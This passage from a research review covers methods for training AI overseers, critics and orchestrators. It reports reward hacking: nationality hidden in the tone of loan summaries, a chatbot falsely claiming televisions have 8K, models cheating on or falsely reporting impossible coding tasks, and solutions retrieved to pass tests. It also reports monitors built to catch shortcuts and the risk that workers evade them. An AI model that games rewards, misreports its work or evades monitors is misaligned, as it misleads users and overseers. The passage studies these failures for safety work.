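The grader's skill does not strictly limit the agent's. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly predicts how well the expert would do from the situation each action leads to. The agent can do better by choosing a first step the expert would have missed. This loosens Christiano's limit only if someone can predict the expert's results accurately.

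MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming test, an agent could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. This gap is serious for overseers because one that reads a change and gives a single verdict may have only one step, and its obvious way to cheat is to write a convincing justification for a bad verdict.

The cheating came back when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the grader's forecast in the loan test with a simulation of what happens next. They gave the rewritten application to a frozen model and used its decision as the approval. The agent learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions varied with the tone.

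They describe a range of ways to construct approval: a grader can predict how they would finish the task themselves, use prediction markets or simulations, or observe the real result. They expect that the more approval depends on actual outcomes, the more reward the agent will earn and the less safe it will be. Nobody has yet tested the whole range in a realistic setting.

### Simulating the outcome before judging

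Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *RLHS*. They argue that the forecast is the weak point, because an AI can change what people expect. An adviser rewarded at the end of a conversation has a reason to make the customer too optimistic.

Researchers trained chatbots to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. With immediate feedback, an evaluator compares two conversations as soon as they end. With hindsight feedback, the simulated customer first decides what to buy, and a world model, which predicts what happens next, reports whether the purchase met the customer's need. The evaluator chooses the better conversation only after this report. During training, a large language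 model served as both the evaluator and the world model.

Liang and colleagues also measured each customer's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 for a suitable television scores 0.8 if the cheapest suitable one costs $1,000.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
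|---|---|---|
| **Simulated customers** | | |
| Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| True utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| **Human participants** | | |
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The simulated customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the human study, which used a different model and training algorithm, the 200 participants gave the two chatbots almost equal ratings before learning what they had bought. Those ratings alone would have given a trainer no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

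The simulation did not have to be very accurate. True utility was still 0.12, down from 0.18, when the small model being trained also served as the world model. Liang and colleagues explain that the world model can work without seeing the conversation. Its mistakes then don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't gain by influencing them.

But the simulation has to run for long enough. Suppose it covers $N$ steps, and each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous one's. The error in comparing two chatbots is then at most

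$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. As a share of the largest possible difference between the chatbots, this is $\gamma^{N+1}$. With daily steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error could be as much as 73% of that difference after 30 days and 22% after 150. These limits assume that the simulation is accurate. A simulation of the shop would also have to include an AI that deletes odd-looking filters and a supplier that withdraws a product, which is much harder than looking up whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations.

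Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight feedback deals with flattery, a single-step hack, but makes multi-step hacks possible. Their loan experiment supports the objection, but the recorded answers in it were themselves bad because they rewarded discrimination by nationality, so a more accurate view of the outcome made the agent's behavior worse. A more accurate view helped the adviser in the shopping task, where the simulated outcome was close to what the customer wanted and persuasion could not change a television's resolution.

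Hindsight makes more sense when the trainer trusts the measure of the outcome but not people's forecasts, and foresight when the measure is unreliable and the grader is hard to fool. In code review, both the forecasts and the measure are unreliable. A crash is certainly bad, but a short simulation without a crash is a poor test of whether a change was sound.

### Learning from events that have already happened

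A trainer can use real outcomes without waiting for them by using past situations and hiding what happened next. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this with news events. They chose a cut-off date and wrote a yes-or-no question about whether an event would happen afterwards. The model being trained, the predictor, read only articles from before the cut-off and estimated the probability that the event would happen. Another model, the resolver, read later articles and determined whether it had.

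The resolver doesn't need better judgment than the predictor, because it has news from after the cut-off. In MONA, the grader also has to predict the future, and may miss the same things as the agent. The resolver also never receives the predictor's answer, so the predictor can't use that answer to argue for a favourable verdict. The resolver can still make consistent mistakes, such as missing events that received little coverage, and the predictor could learn to match those mistakes.

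The reward is the log score:

$$\text{reward} = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, forecasting 70% scores −0.61 on average and forecasting 90% scores −0.76, so overconfidence lowers the average score.

For each question, the predictor made four attempts, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four. All four attempts predicted the same event, so comparing them removed some of the effect of luck. But when something unlikely happened, training still favoured the attempt that had given it the highest probability, whether or not that attempt was sensible.

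Turtel and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions dated July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on later questions, 500 from the same automated process and 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus.

| | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, automated questions | Calibration error, automated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
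| Qwen3-32B, untrained on outcomes | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, seven forecasts combined | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from how often the events happen. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the original model did barely better. Training on outcomes made the model more accurate than one seven times its size and roughly halved its calibration error on the Metaculus questions.

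This is encouraging for overseers, but an overseer's verdict on code determines whether the code runs, so an archive of old code changes would have almost no outcomes for the rejected ones. Election forecasts don't have this problem because they don't change who wins. Turtel and colleagues also discarded questions that the resolver couldn't answer with high confidence, and their events took at most several weeks to resolve. Code review produces many ambiguous cases and much longer delays.

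Old examples are also less useful when the workers keep changing. To stop the model from remembering the answers, Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after its training data ended. If outcomes take five months and the training data ended eight months ago, the usable approvals were made between thirteen and five months ago. The company may have since replaced many of the workers that wrote that code. Its private code may never have been in the training data, in which case it could also use older examples, but the newest would still be five months old.

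Some outcomes are too dangerous to observe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, if an overseer's job is to stop a worker from doing something catastrophic, the most direct way to discover a false approval is to let the catastrophe happen.

### Training on work that is easy to check

The trainer could instead avoid late outcomes by having the overseer practise on planted bugs and mathematical proofs, where the right verdict is available immediately. The trainer would hope that this teaches the overseer to review carefully in general, including when it later reviews changes whose effects take months to appear.

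*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why relying on an earlier signal is risky. The paper is about using AI to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, but its argument also applies to training overseers. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, are easy to judge. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgment of the results is systematically wrong.

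When trainers can't reliably grade the task they care about, they may train a model on tasks with clear answers instead. They then have no reliable direct way to check whether the skill carried over, because that would require grading the model's work on the task they care about. For example, a developer who wants an AI to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty poorly, the AI could become very good at predicting their results without learning to design better tests.

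Skill at checkable work also doesn't guarantee honest reporting on harder work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which models were given impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and impossible tasks are an extreme case. But an overseer that had learned to appear successful in the same way would be most misleading in cases nobody could check.

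One argument is that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will improve a model's judgment generally, since models already do well at tasks without clear right answers, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues respond that people are good at recognising good writing, so developers could train models on it directly, without relying on transfer from checkable tasks.

The experiments with advisers and forecasters provide better evidence for transfer. Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot with hindsight on shopping tasks alone, and its average score on separate tests for made-up information improved from 0.44 to 0.50. The version trained on immediate feedback fell to 0.43. The forecaster trained on automatically generated questions also improved on questions written by people. These results suggest that skills, and probably bad habits, can carry over to related tasks, but the researchers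 could measure this only because the new tasks had answers.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on completed research problems whose results could not have been in a model's training data. A similar test is possible for code review. A trainer could train an overseer on planted bugs, show it real changes from last year, and check its verdicts against the incidents that followed. This would still miss faults nobody discovered, but it would measure how well the training transfers to real changes without delaying that training. The objection is much harder to answer where outcomes never appear or would be catastrophic.

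### Early forecasts against late outcomes

How bad can an early signal be before it's better to wait? It depends on whether its errors are random.

Overseers A and B from the earlier calculation give correct verdicts 80% and 90% of the time. Telling them apart by project results took about 8,700 cases each, or eight months including the wait for those results.

If a forecaster immediately marks each verdict as right or wrong, and 20% of its marks are wrong at random, A will appear to be right 68% of the time and B 74%. By the same formula, telling them apart takes about 900 cases each, or nine days. Even a mediocre forecaster is far more useful than waiting for the outcomes, as long as its mistakes don't depend on which overseer it is marking.

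But suppose the forecaster recognises every correct verdict but misses 75% of A's mistakes, because A makes the same kinds of mistakes as the forecaster, and only 20% of B's. A then appears right 95% of the time and B 92%. The trainer picks A, although the slower real outcomes would still show that B is better. Collecting more forecasts only makes the trainer more confident in the wrong choice.

The experiments fit this pattern. MONA still worked with a lot of random noise in its foresight signal. The immediate feedback used to train the shopping chatbot was wrong in a consistent direction, and the chatbot's customers would have done better to buy nothing.

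| | What researchers trained | When the signal arrives | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues: predict the consequences | Workers | Immediately | The grader's blind spots |
| Liang and colleagues: simulate the outcome | Advisers | After a simulation | Events missing from the simulation |
| Turtel and colleagues: use past outcomes | A forecaster | Immediately for old cases; after the full delay for new ones | Unresolved cases and outdated examples |

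A trainer could combine the methods by training a forecaster on real outcomes and then using its forecasts to reward an overseer every day. None of these experiments tried that. Farquhar and colleagues warn about a similar arrangement in which a grader relies on a prediction market. In the loan test, traders might notice the hints about nationality and correctly predict a high score, leading the grader to approve a hack that the grader hadn't noticed. In the shop, if staff who watch new releases always catch faults in the payment code, a forecaster trained on incident records would learn that careless approvals of that code rarely cause incidents, and it would reward the overseer for making them.

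## Experiments that reward a critic through another model's work

A critic affects the final code only through the worker, so its comments have no outcome of their own, however long the trainer waits. Most researchers who train critics therefore have a worker answer a question, the critic comment on the answer, and the worker revise it, then base the critic's reward on the revision. Orchestrators can learn through other models' work in a similar way.

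Experiments with this loop involve almost no delay, so they isolate mediation well but don't test what happens when a result takes five months. Most use maths problems, programming exercises or web pages, which a program can check at once, and the rest use writing that an AI judge scores immediately.

### Rewarding comments when the revised code works

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to programming problems with a method called CTRL. The worker and the critic both started as the same open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and the worker stayed frozen while the critic trained. Each critique contained an analysis of the code, suggestions for improving it and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The worker then rewrote the code, and the critic received a reward of 1 if the new version passed all of the problem's tests and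 0 otherwise.

Few comments lead to a successful revision, so a critic with no prior training in critiquing rarely earns a reward. Xie and colleagues therefore began with supervised learning. They showed the model the test results, had it write critiques, and trained it to produce the same critiques without seeing the results. After this training, the critic's comments led the worker to fix 3.5% of all solutions but break 3.0%. After reinforcement learning, the worker fixed 4.7% and broke 0.9%.

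The reward for a critique was very noisy because the same critique could lead to a good revision or a bad one. Xie and colleagues tried training a second network to predict the reward, but its predictions were too unreliable to serve as a baseline. They had more success sampling several critiques of the same code and comparing each critique's reward with the group's average. This removes the effect of the problem's difficulty, but not the randomness in each revision.

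| Share of problems solved | Hard competition problems | Basic programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 7.9% | 77.8% |
| Untrained critic, five rounds | 9.2% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o as critic, five rounds | 12.5% | 74.6% |
| CTRL critic, one round | 11.8% | 78.8% |
| CTRL critic, five rounds | 16.2% | 78.7% |

On the hard problems, the trained critic did better than GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI. When GPT-4o was the worker, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's success rate from 20.6% to 25.5% after five rounds. The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On a third set of problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic than with the trained one.

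CTRL made the critic much better at helping the worker but did little to improve its verdicts. On a combined score for recognising passing and failing code, where 100 is perfect, the original model scored 61.2. Supervised learning raised this to 68.6 and reinforcement learning only to 69.1.

### Why the critic becomes too cautious or too aggressive

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, investigated this gap between helpfulness and discriminability. They used school maths problems, a small model as critic and another copy of it as a frozen worker. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if the worker's first answer $y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $R(y')$ be the same for the revision $y'$. They tried three indirect rewards, which depend on what the worker does with the comment:

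$$r_{\text{refine}} = R(y')$$

$$r_{\Delta} = R(y') - R(y)$$

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{wrong answer becomes right} \\ 0.2 & \text{right answer stays right} \\ 0 & \text{revision is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Rewarding the critic for a correct revision, or for the change in correctness, made it too cautious. The worker spoiled fewer right answers, but it didn't fix many more wrong ones. The bonus for corrections made the critic too aggressive, so the worker fixed more wrong answers but remained likely to spoil right ones. Each of these rewards made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

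An invented example shows why. Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time and leaves approved answers alone. A critic rewarded for correct revisions then earns 0.70 per question by approving everything, even though it finds no errors. A second critic objects to everything, and the worker responds by fixing 30% of its wrong answers and spoiling 15% of its right ones. A third gives the correct verdict on 85% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, and its objections lead the worker to fix and spoil answers at the same rates. The last column adds a direct reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, whatever the worker does next.

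| Average reward per question | Correct revision | Change in correctness | Correction bonus | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.700 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.70 |
| Objects to everything | 0.685 | −0.015 | 0.209 | 0.30 |
| Correct verdict 85% of the time | 0.761 | 0.061 | 0.213 | 0.85 |

When the critic is rewarded for a correct revision, objecting is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. With the correction bonus, a 9% chance is enough. A critic that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones has to treat each one as 30% likely to be wrong, so it does best by approving everything under the first reward and objecting to everything under the second. Once it objects to everything, learning to judge well adds only 0.004 to the correction bonus it earns.

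Rewarding the critic for the change in correctness doesn't help, because the critic cannot affect $R(y)$, the correctness of the original answer. Subtracting $R(y)$ lowers the reward for every possible comment on that answer by the same amount, so on average training pushes the critic in the same direction as it would without the subtraction.

The skilled critic still receives the highest reward in every column, so in principle training on any of these rewards could produce such a critic. But its advantage is harder to detect through the worker's revisions. By the formula used earlier to compare overseers, distinguishing it from the critic that approves everything takes about 830 cases per critic with the correct-revision reward and about 120 with the direct reward.

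### Learning to judge before learning to help

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages of 500 steps each. In the first, the critic earns only the direct reward for a correct verdict, $r_{\text{dis}}$, so the worker's revisions don't matter. In the second, training maximises

$$R(y') + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2\, \text{KL}$$

where KL measures how far the critic's behaviour has moved from where the first stage left it, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weights. The critic can learn to write more useful comments, but it loses reward if its verdicts get worse.

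Xi and colleagues compared the result with other methods, including CTRL, on competition maths problems.

| | Right answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | n/a |
| Supervised learning only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Critique-RL, both stages done twice | 51.0% | 86.5% |

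The worker's first answers were wrong 63.1% of the time, so a critic that rejected everything would have scored 63.1% on verdicts. The supervised critic and CTRL barely beat that. The first stage of Critique-RL improved verdict accuracy by 12 percentage points over supervised learning, but this added less than 2 points to the worker's accuracy. In one example, after the first stage, the critic noticed the worker's error but gave bad advice, and the revision was wrong. After the second stage, its advice on the same answer led to a correct revision.

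Removing the verdict reward and the KL penalty from the second stage lowered the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%, and the worker's accuracy fell to 47.3%. Skipping the first stage hurt the worker slightly less, lowering its accuracy to 47.6%.

The results with stronger workers are less favourable. Xi and colleagues trained several critics and paired each with a reasoning model that got 84.6% of one set of maths problems right by itself. The critics trained with other methods judged its answers correctly between 83.4% and 84.8% of the time, about as often as if they had approved every answer. The critic trained with Critique-RL judged correctly 93.0% of the time, yet the worker's final accuracy with it was only 86.6%, compared with 85.8% with the best of the other critics.

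On a harder and more varied set of problems, the same worker was right 21.6% of the time. Critique-RL's verdicts were right 51% of the time, more than twice as often as the other critics', but a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 78% of the time. The worker's accuracy rose by 7 to 9 points with each critic, so a trainer who looked only at the revisions could hardly have distinguished a critic that was right half the time from one that was right a fifth of the time.

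### How much of the improvement came from the comment

Writing has no answer key, so researchers have an AI judge compare the revision with the original. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) sets the critic's reward to the share of revisions that the judge prefers. The worker revises its text five times for each comment, and the judge compares each revision with the original twice, with the order swapped. Averaging the ten judgments makes the reward depend less on luck in any one revision.

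The method worked on dialogue, summaries, question answering, maths and code. With the best critic, the judge preferred the revision 84% of the time, up from 76% before training. But the judge still preferred the revision 73% of the time when the worker revised its own answers without a critique, so most of the reward would have been there without the critic.

Rewarding critics for comments that look good works no better. Yu and colleagues also trained critics on another model's preferences between pairs of comments. People preferred one such critic's comments to those of two untrained critics, but all three critics' comments led to about equally good revisions.

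In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) explain part of the mismatch. When they replaced the critic with a larger model and kept the same worker, a judge rated the comments higher, but the revisions hardly improved. The revisions improved much more when they kept the comments the same and used a larger worker model. The value of a comment therefore depends on which worker uses it. For example, a small model may be unable to use a correct but subtle remark about the structure of an argument.

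TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, is a reward from 1 to 10 that a judge assigns after reading the instruction, the first draft, the comment and the revision together. The judge checks whether the comment names a real weakness, whether the worker followed the comment, whether the revision reduced that weakness, and whether the text still follows the instruction. A vague comment followed by a lucky improvement should score badly, as should a correct comment that the worker could not use.

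To test this, they gave the same worker different kinds of feedback on the same drafts, which averaged 72.33 on a writing benchmark.

| What the worker received | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| A TAIScore critic's comment on a different draft | +0.55 |
| No comment | +0.97 |
| A generic comment | +1.01 |
| A comment from an untrained critic 15 times larger | +1.49 |
| A comment from a critic rewarded for good comments | +1.90 |
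| A comment from a critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| A comment from a critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

A second attempt alone would have produced nearly half of the gain seen with the critic rewarded for better revisions. The result for mismatched comments shows that the content of the TAIScore comments mattered.

The comparison does not show that rewarding revisions trains the critic toward the wrong behavior. When several comments on the same draft are compared, the improvement the worker would have made anyway is the same for each on average, so it cancels out. Luck still affects the rewards, especially when each comment gets only one revision. TAIScore tries to remove that luck by having a judge assess how the improvement came about, much as the hindsight baseline does in the Alice and Megan example. The drawback is that the judge's opinion about cause and effect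 replaces a direct comparison.

Kim and colleagues checked whether their judge's judgments were specific to that model. A second model, from a different company, rescored 800 revisions and picked the same best comment for 89.5% of the prompts. Both models could still make the same mistake, such as giving credit when a revision repeats the wording of a comment without fixing the problem.

### Judging against helping on web pages

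*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called WebLoop to test which of the two skills a trainer should reward if it can reward only one. One model writes a web page, criticises it and revises it. A browser then clicks through the page and checks whether it meets each requirement, such as hiding a poll's results until the visitor has voted. When criticising, the model sees the requirements and the source code, but not the browser's results.

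For discriminability, the critic predicts whether the page meets each requirement. Its score is

$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1$$

where $a_{\text{fail}}$ is its accuracy on requirements the page fails and $a_{\text{pass}}$ its accuracy on those the page meets. A critic that approves everything gets $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, so it can no longer earn 0.70 just because most of the work is good. The critic that was right 85% of the time in the earlier example would earn 0.70 here.

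The critic's helpfulness reward, $H$, is the average improvement in the browser's score over three revisions that the worker makes in response to each comment. WebLoop uses $D$ alone as the critic's reward for the first 15 updates and $H + 0.2D$ after that. Meng and colleagues trained alternative versions and measured the first drafts and the revisions on two benchmarks.

| Critic's reward | WebRise: first draft → revision | WebGen-Bench: first draft → revision |
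|---|---|---|
| No critic | 35.6 → 40.0 | 22.6 → 26.7 |
| Discriminability only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Discriminability first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

Rewarding discriminability first and then adding a reward for helpfulness produced the best pages on both benchmarks, which supports the order used in Critique-RL. Neither reward was clearly better alone, since discriminability led to better pages on WebRise and helpfulness to slightly better ones on WebGen-Bench. On WebRise, rewarding only helpfulness produced worse final pages than training the worker to revise without a critic.

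The table also shows that training the model as a critic changes how it writes first drafts, because one model plays every role. The staged version has the best revisions partly because its first drafts are much better. Rewarding only helpfulness produced the largest improvement from draft to revision, 11.9 points. That improvement may matter more than the final score for a company whose overseer and workers are separate models.

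### When the worker outgrows the reward

All of these critics learned to help a particular worker, but workers change over time. As a worker improves, the reward becomes less informative. Suppose training compares four comments on the same answer, and each revision has a 70% chance of being right. All four comments earn the same reward about 25% of the time, in which case the critic learns nothing from comparing them. If the chance rises to 95%, this happens about 81% of the time.

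A critic that used to help can also start to do harm. If the worker is right with probability $p$, and the critic's comments lead it to fix a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoil a share $s$ of its right ones, the critic helps only while

$$(1-p)f > ps$$

Xie and colleagues simulated a strong critic with $f = 30\%$ and $s = 10\%$. One round with this critic raises a weak worker's accuracy from 10% to 36% but lowers a strong worker's from 85% to 81%. The break-even point is 75%. Their experiments with real models fit this pattern. Five rounds of comments from GPT-4o helped on the hard programming problems and hurt on the basic ones, where the worker had started at 78%. However, this comparison varied the difficulty of the problems rather than the worker's training.

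Kim and colleagues tested more directly how much the match between critic and worker matters. They trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different worker, then used all three to help train one of those workers. Its score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, 2.75 with a critic trained for a smaller model of the same family, and 2.29 with one trained for a still smaller model from another company.

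The critic and worker then took turns learning for three rounds. The worker reached 76.72, compared with 75.96 when the critic trained once and stayed fixed. In a blind test, people preferred the texts from the updated pair on 36 of 50 prompts and those from the fixed critic's worker on 5. Part of this gain may have come from fresher examples rather than from updating the critic. The worker with the fixed critic learned from 6,000 examples in one batch, whereas the other learned from three batches of 2,000, each based on its latest drafts.

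WebLoop provides some evidence that a critic's skill can carry over to workers other than the one it trained with. Meng and colleagues saved copies of both models after 20, 30 and 45 updates and tested every pairing of critic and worker. Later critics gave better results with every worker, including earlier ones. But the workers were at most 25 updates apart, which is a short time for a worker to change. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that critics trained to score unfinished coding runs can be sensitive to changes in the worker or in the software through which it acts.

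### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models used in many of these experiments, makes the stronger claim that no fixed reward can remain effective as the worker's ability grows. It argues that any reward only approximates what people want, and that a better worker finds more of the gaps between the two.

Their clearest evidence comes from training a model to fix software bugs. The tasks came from real changes on GitHub, and the reward depended on whether the repaired code passed the tests. The team had removed later changes from the project history and cut off internet access wherever a task didn't need it, but the model still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of the runs they reviewed. Of those runs, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all runs, so reinforcement learning would tend to make such searches more common.

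The team added a monitor that reads each run's commands, file edits and web requests, and penalises known shortcuts. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer inspected new runs for shortcuts that the monitor had missed, and the team added recurring ones to its list. These are the averages on three benchmarks of software repair:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
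| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

A trainer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the worse model. In the run without the monitor, the model could pass the tests on a growing share of tasks while the share it solved honestly fell sharply late in training, so the reward was useful at first but stopped being useful within the same run.

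This supports the claim for one reward with a known weakness. It doesn't show that the updates were necessary, because there is no comparison with a monitor that wasn't updated. The same monitor was also used to judge which solutions were honest, so any shortcut it missed would look like a success. A worker trained against an inaccurate monitor may learn to evade it, which matters more when overseers are layered.

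Another experiment by the team suggests that a better fixed reward can keep working for longer. When a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. The team then built a judge that clicks buttons, fills in forms and watches what the page does. With this judge, the model got higher test scores and its code length stayed stable. The team describes no updates to the judge during that run. Kim and colleagues also kept the same judge through all three rounds while the critic and the worker changed, and people still preferred the results.

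The claim is too strong if taken literally. A formal proof checker is a fixed reward, and a cleverer worker doesn't make it accept invalid proofs, although someone still has to state the right theorem. A more defensible claim is that a reward with a gap stops working once the worker can find the gap, which can happen before training ends. Trainers should therefore track a measure the worker isn't rewarded for, such as the honest success rate in the software experiment.

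People's reactions to a worker are one signal that updates by itself. The Qwen team had an AI judge label how developers responded to a coding assistant over about 536,000 exchanges. After the opening requests, 20% of the responses were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral, because satisfied people mostly just ask for the next thing. Training on these labels produced 59.8% success on one software benchmark, compared with 54.2% for ordinary supervised learning on the same conversations. But developers react within minutes, so the labels can miss problems that appear later. In the shop example, the approved change would have drawn no complaint, so its label would have been neutral.

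Delay would also make drift harder to detect. A trainer can check for drift by giving an old comment to the latest worker and seeing whether it still helps, which takes minutes when tests are available but would take months with late outcomes.

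## Experiments that train an AI to direct other AIs

An orchestrator affects the result even less directly than a critic does. A critic comments on one piece of work, and the worker revises it immediately. An orchestrator divides a task among several workers and combines what they return, and there is nothing to score until it has done so. If the final answer is wrong, the orchestrator may have divided the task badly, or the workers may have done their parts badly.

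The most detailed public account of training an orchestrator is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's technical report on a model it has since updated. The report describes a system called Agent Swarm, in which the orchestrator has one tool for creating a worker with its own instructions and another for giving a worker a task. Workers can run at the same time, and each sends back a single message when it finishes.

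### Why Moonshot froze the workers

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The workers were saved copies of earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot kept them fixed because the final answer doesn't show which workers did well. Rewarding them for it would reinforce some bad work and penalise some good work. Moonshot also wanted to avoid unstable training, which is a risk when several models learn at once and each has to adapt to the others.

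When the workers are frozen, the trainer doesn't have to divide credit between them and the orchestrator. A worker's output is information the orchestrator receives, like web search results.

The workers' mistakes still affect the reward, though. Suppose an orchestrator divides a task perfectly among five workers, each of which gets its part right 90% of the time. If the answer needs all five parts, it will be wrong 41% of the time, and in those cases the orchestrator gets no reward despite its perfect plan. Freezing the workers at least keeps their error rate steady, so the noise averages out over many attempts.

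The drawback is that the orchestrator learns to direct one particular set of workers, much as a critic learns to help one particular worker. Moonshot trained its orchestrator with small workers first, for efficiency, and then switched to larger ones. An orchestrator that has learned to give small workers very simple tasks may have to unlearn that habit once the workers are larger.

### Rewarding delegation without rewarding busywork

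Moonshot calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. The reward has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating workers, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the workers complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the two extra rewards count.

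The reward for creating workers addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. A likely cause is that an untrained orchestrator delegates badly, so at first it earns more reward by working alone. Once it stops creating workers, it can't learn how to use them.

But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating workers with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and uses $r_{\text{finish}}$ to discourage it.

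In this invented example of how the rewards interact, both weights are 0.3 and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is the number of workers divided by ten. The first column is the chance of a correct result.

| Average reward | Result only | Result + creating workers | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | | | |
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four workers with useful tasks, all finished | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
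| Ten workers with vague tasks, three finished | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| **Later in training** | | | |
| Four workers with useful tasks, all finished | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Ten workers with trivial tasks, all finished | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Early in training, only the full reward favours the sensible plan. Once the orchestrator is good at delegating, the full reward instead favours ten workers with trivial tasks, and the result alone would be a better reward. Moonshot therefore gradually reduces both weights to zero, so that by the end of training the orchestrator learns only from the result.

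The Qwen team kept updating its monitor for software repair, while Moonshot removes its imperfect extra rewards once they have served their purpose. Removing them works only if the remaining reward is sound. It usually is in web research with known answers, but an orchestrator whose results take five months to arrive would have nothing to learn from once the extra rewards were gone.

### Counting only the slowest worker

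Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, which it measures in critical steps. A run consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of workers, and the stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

$S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number taken by worker $i$.

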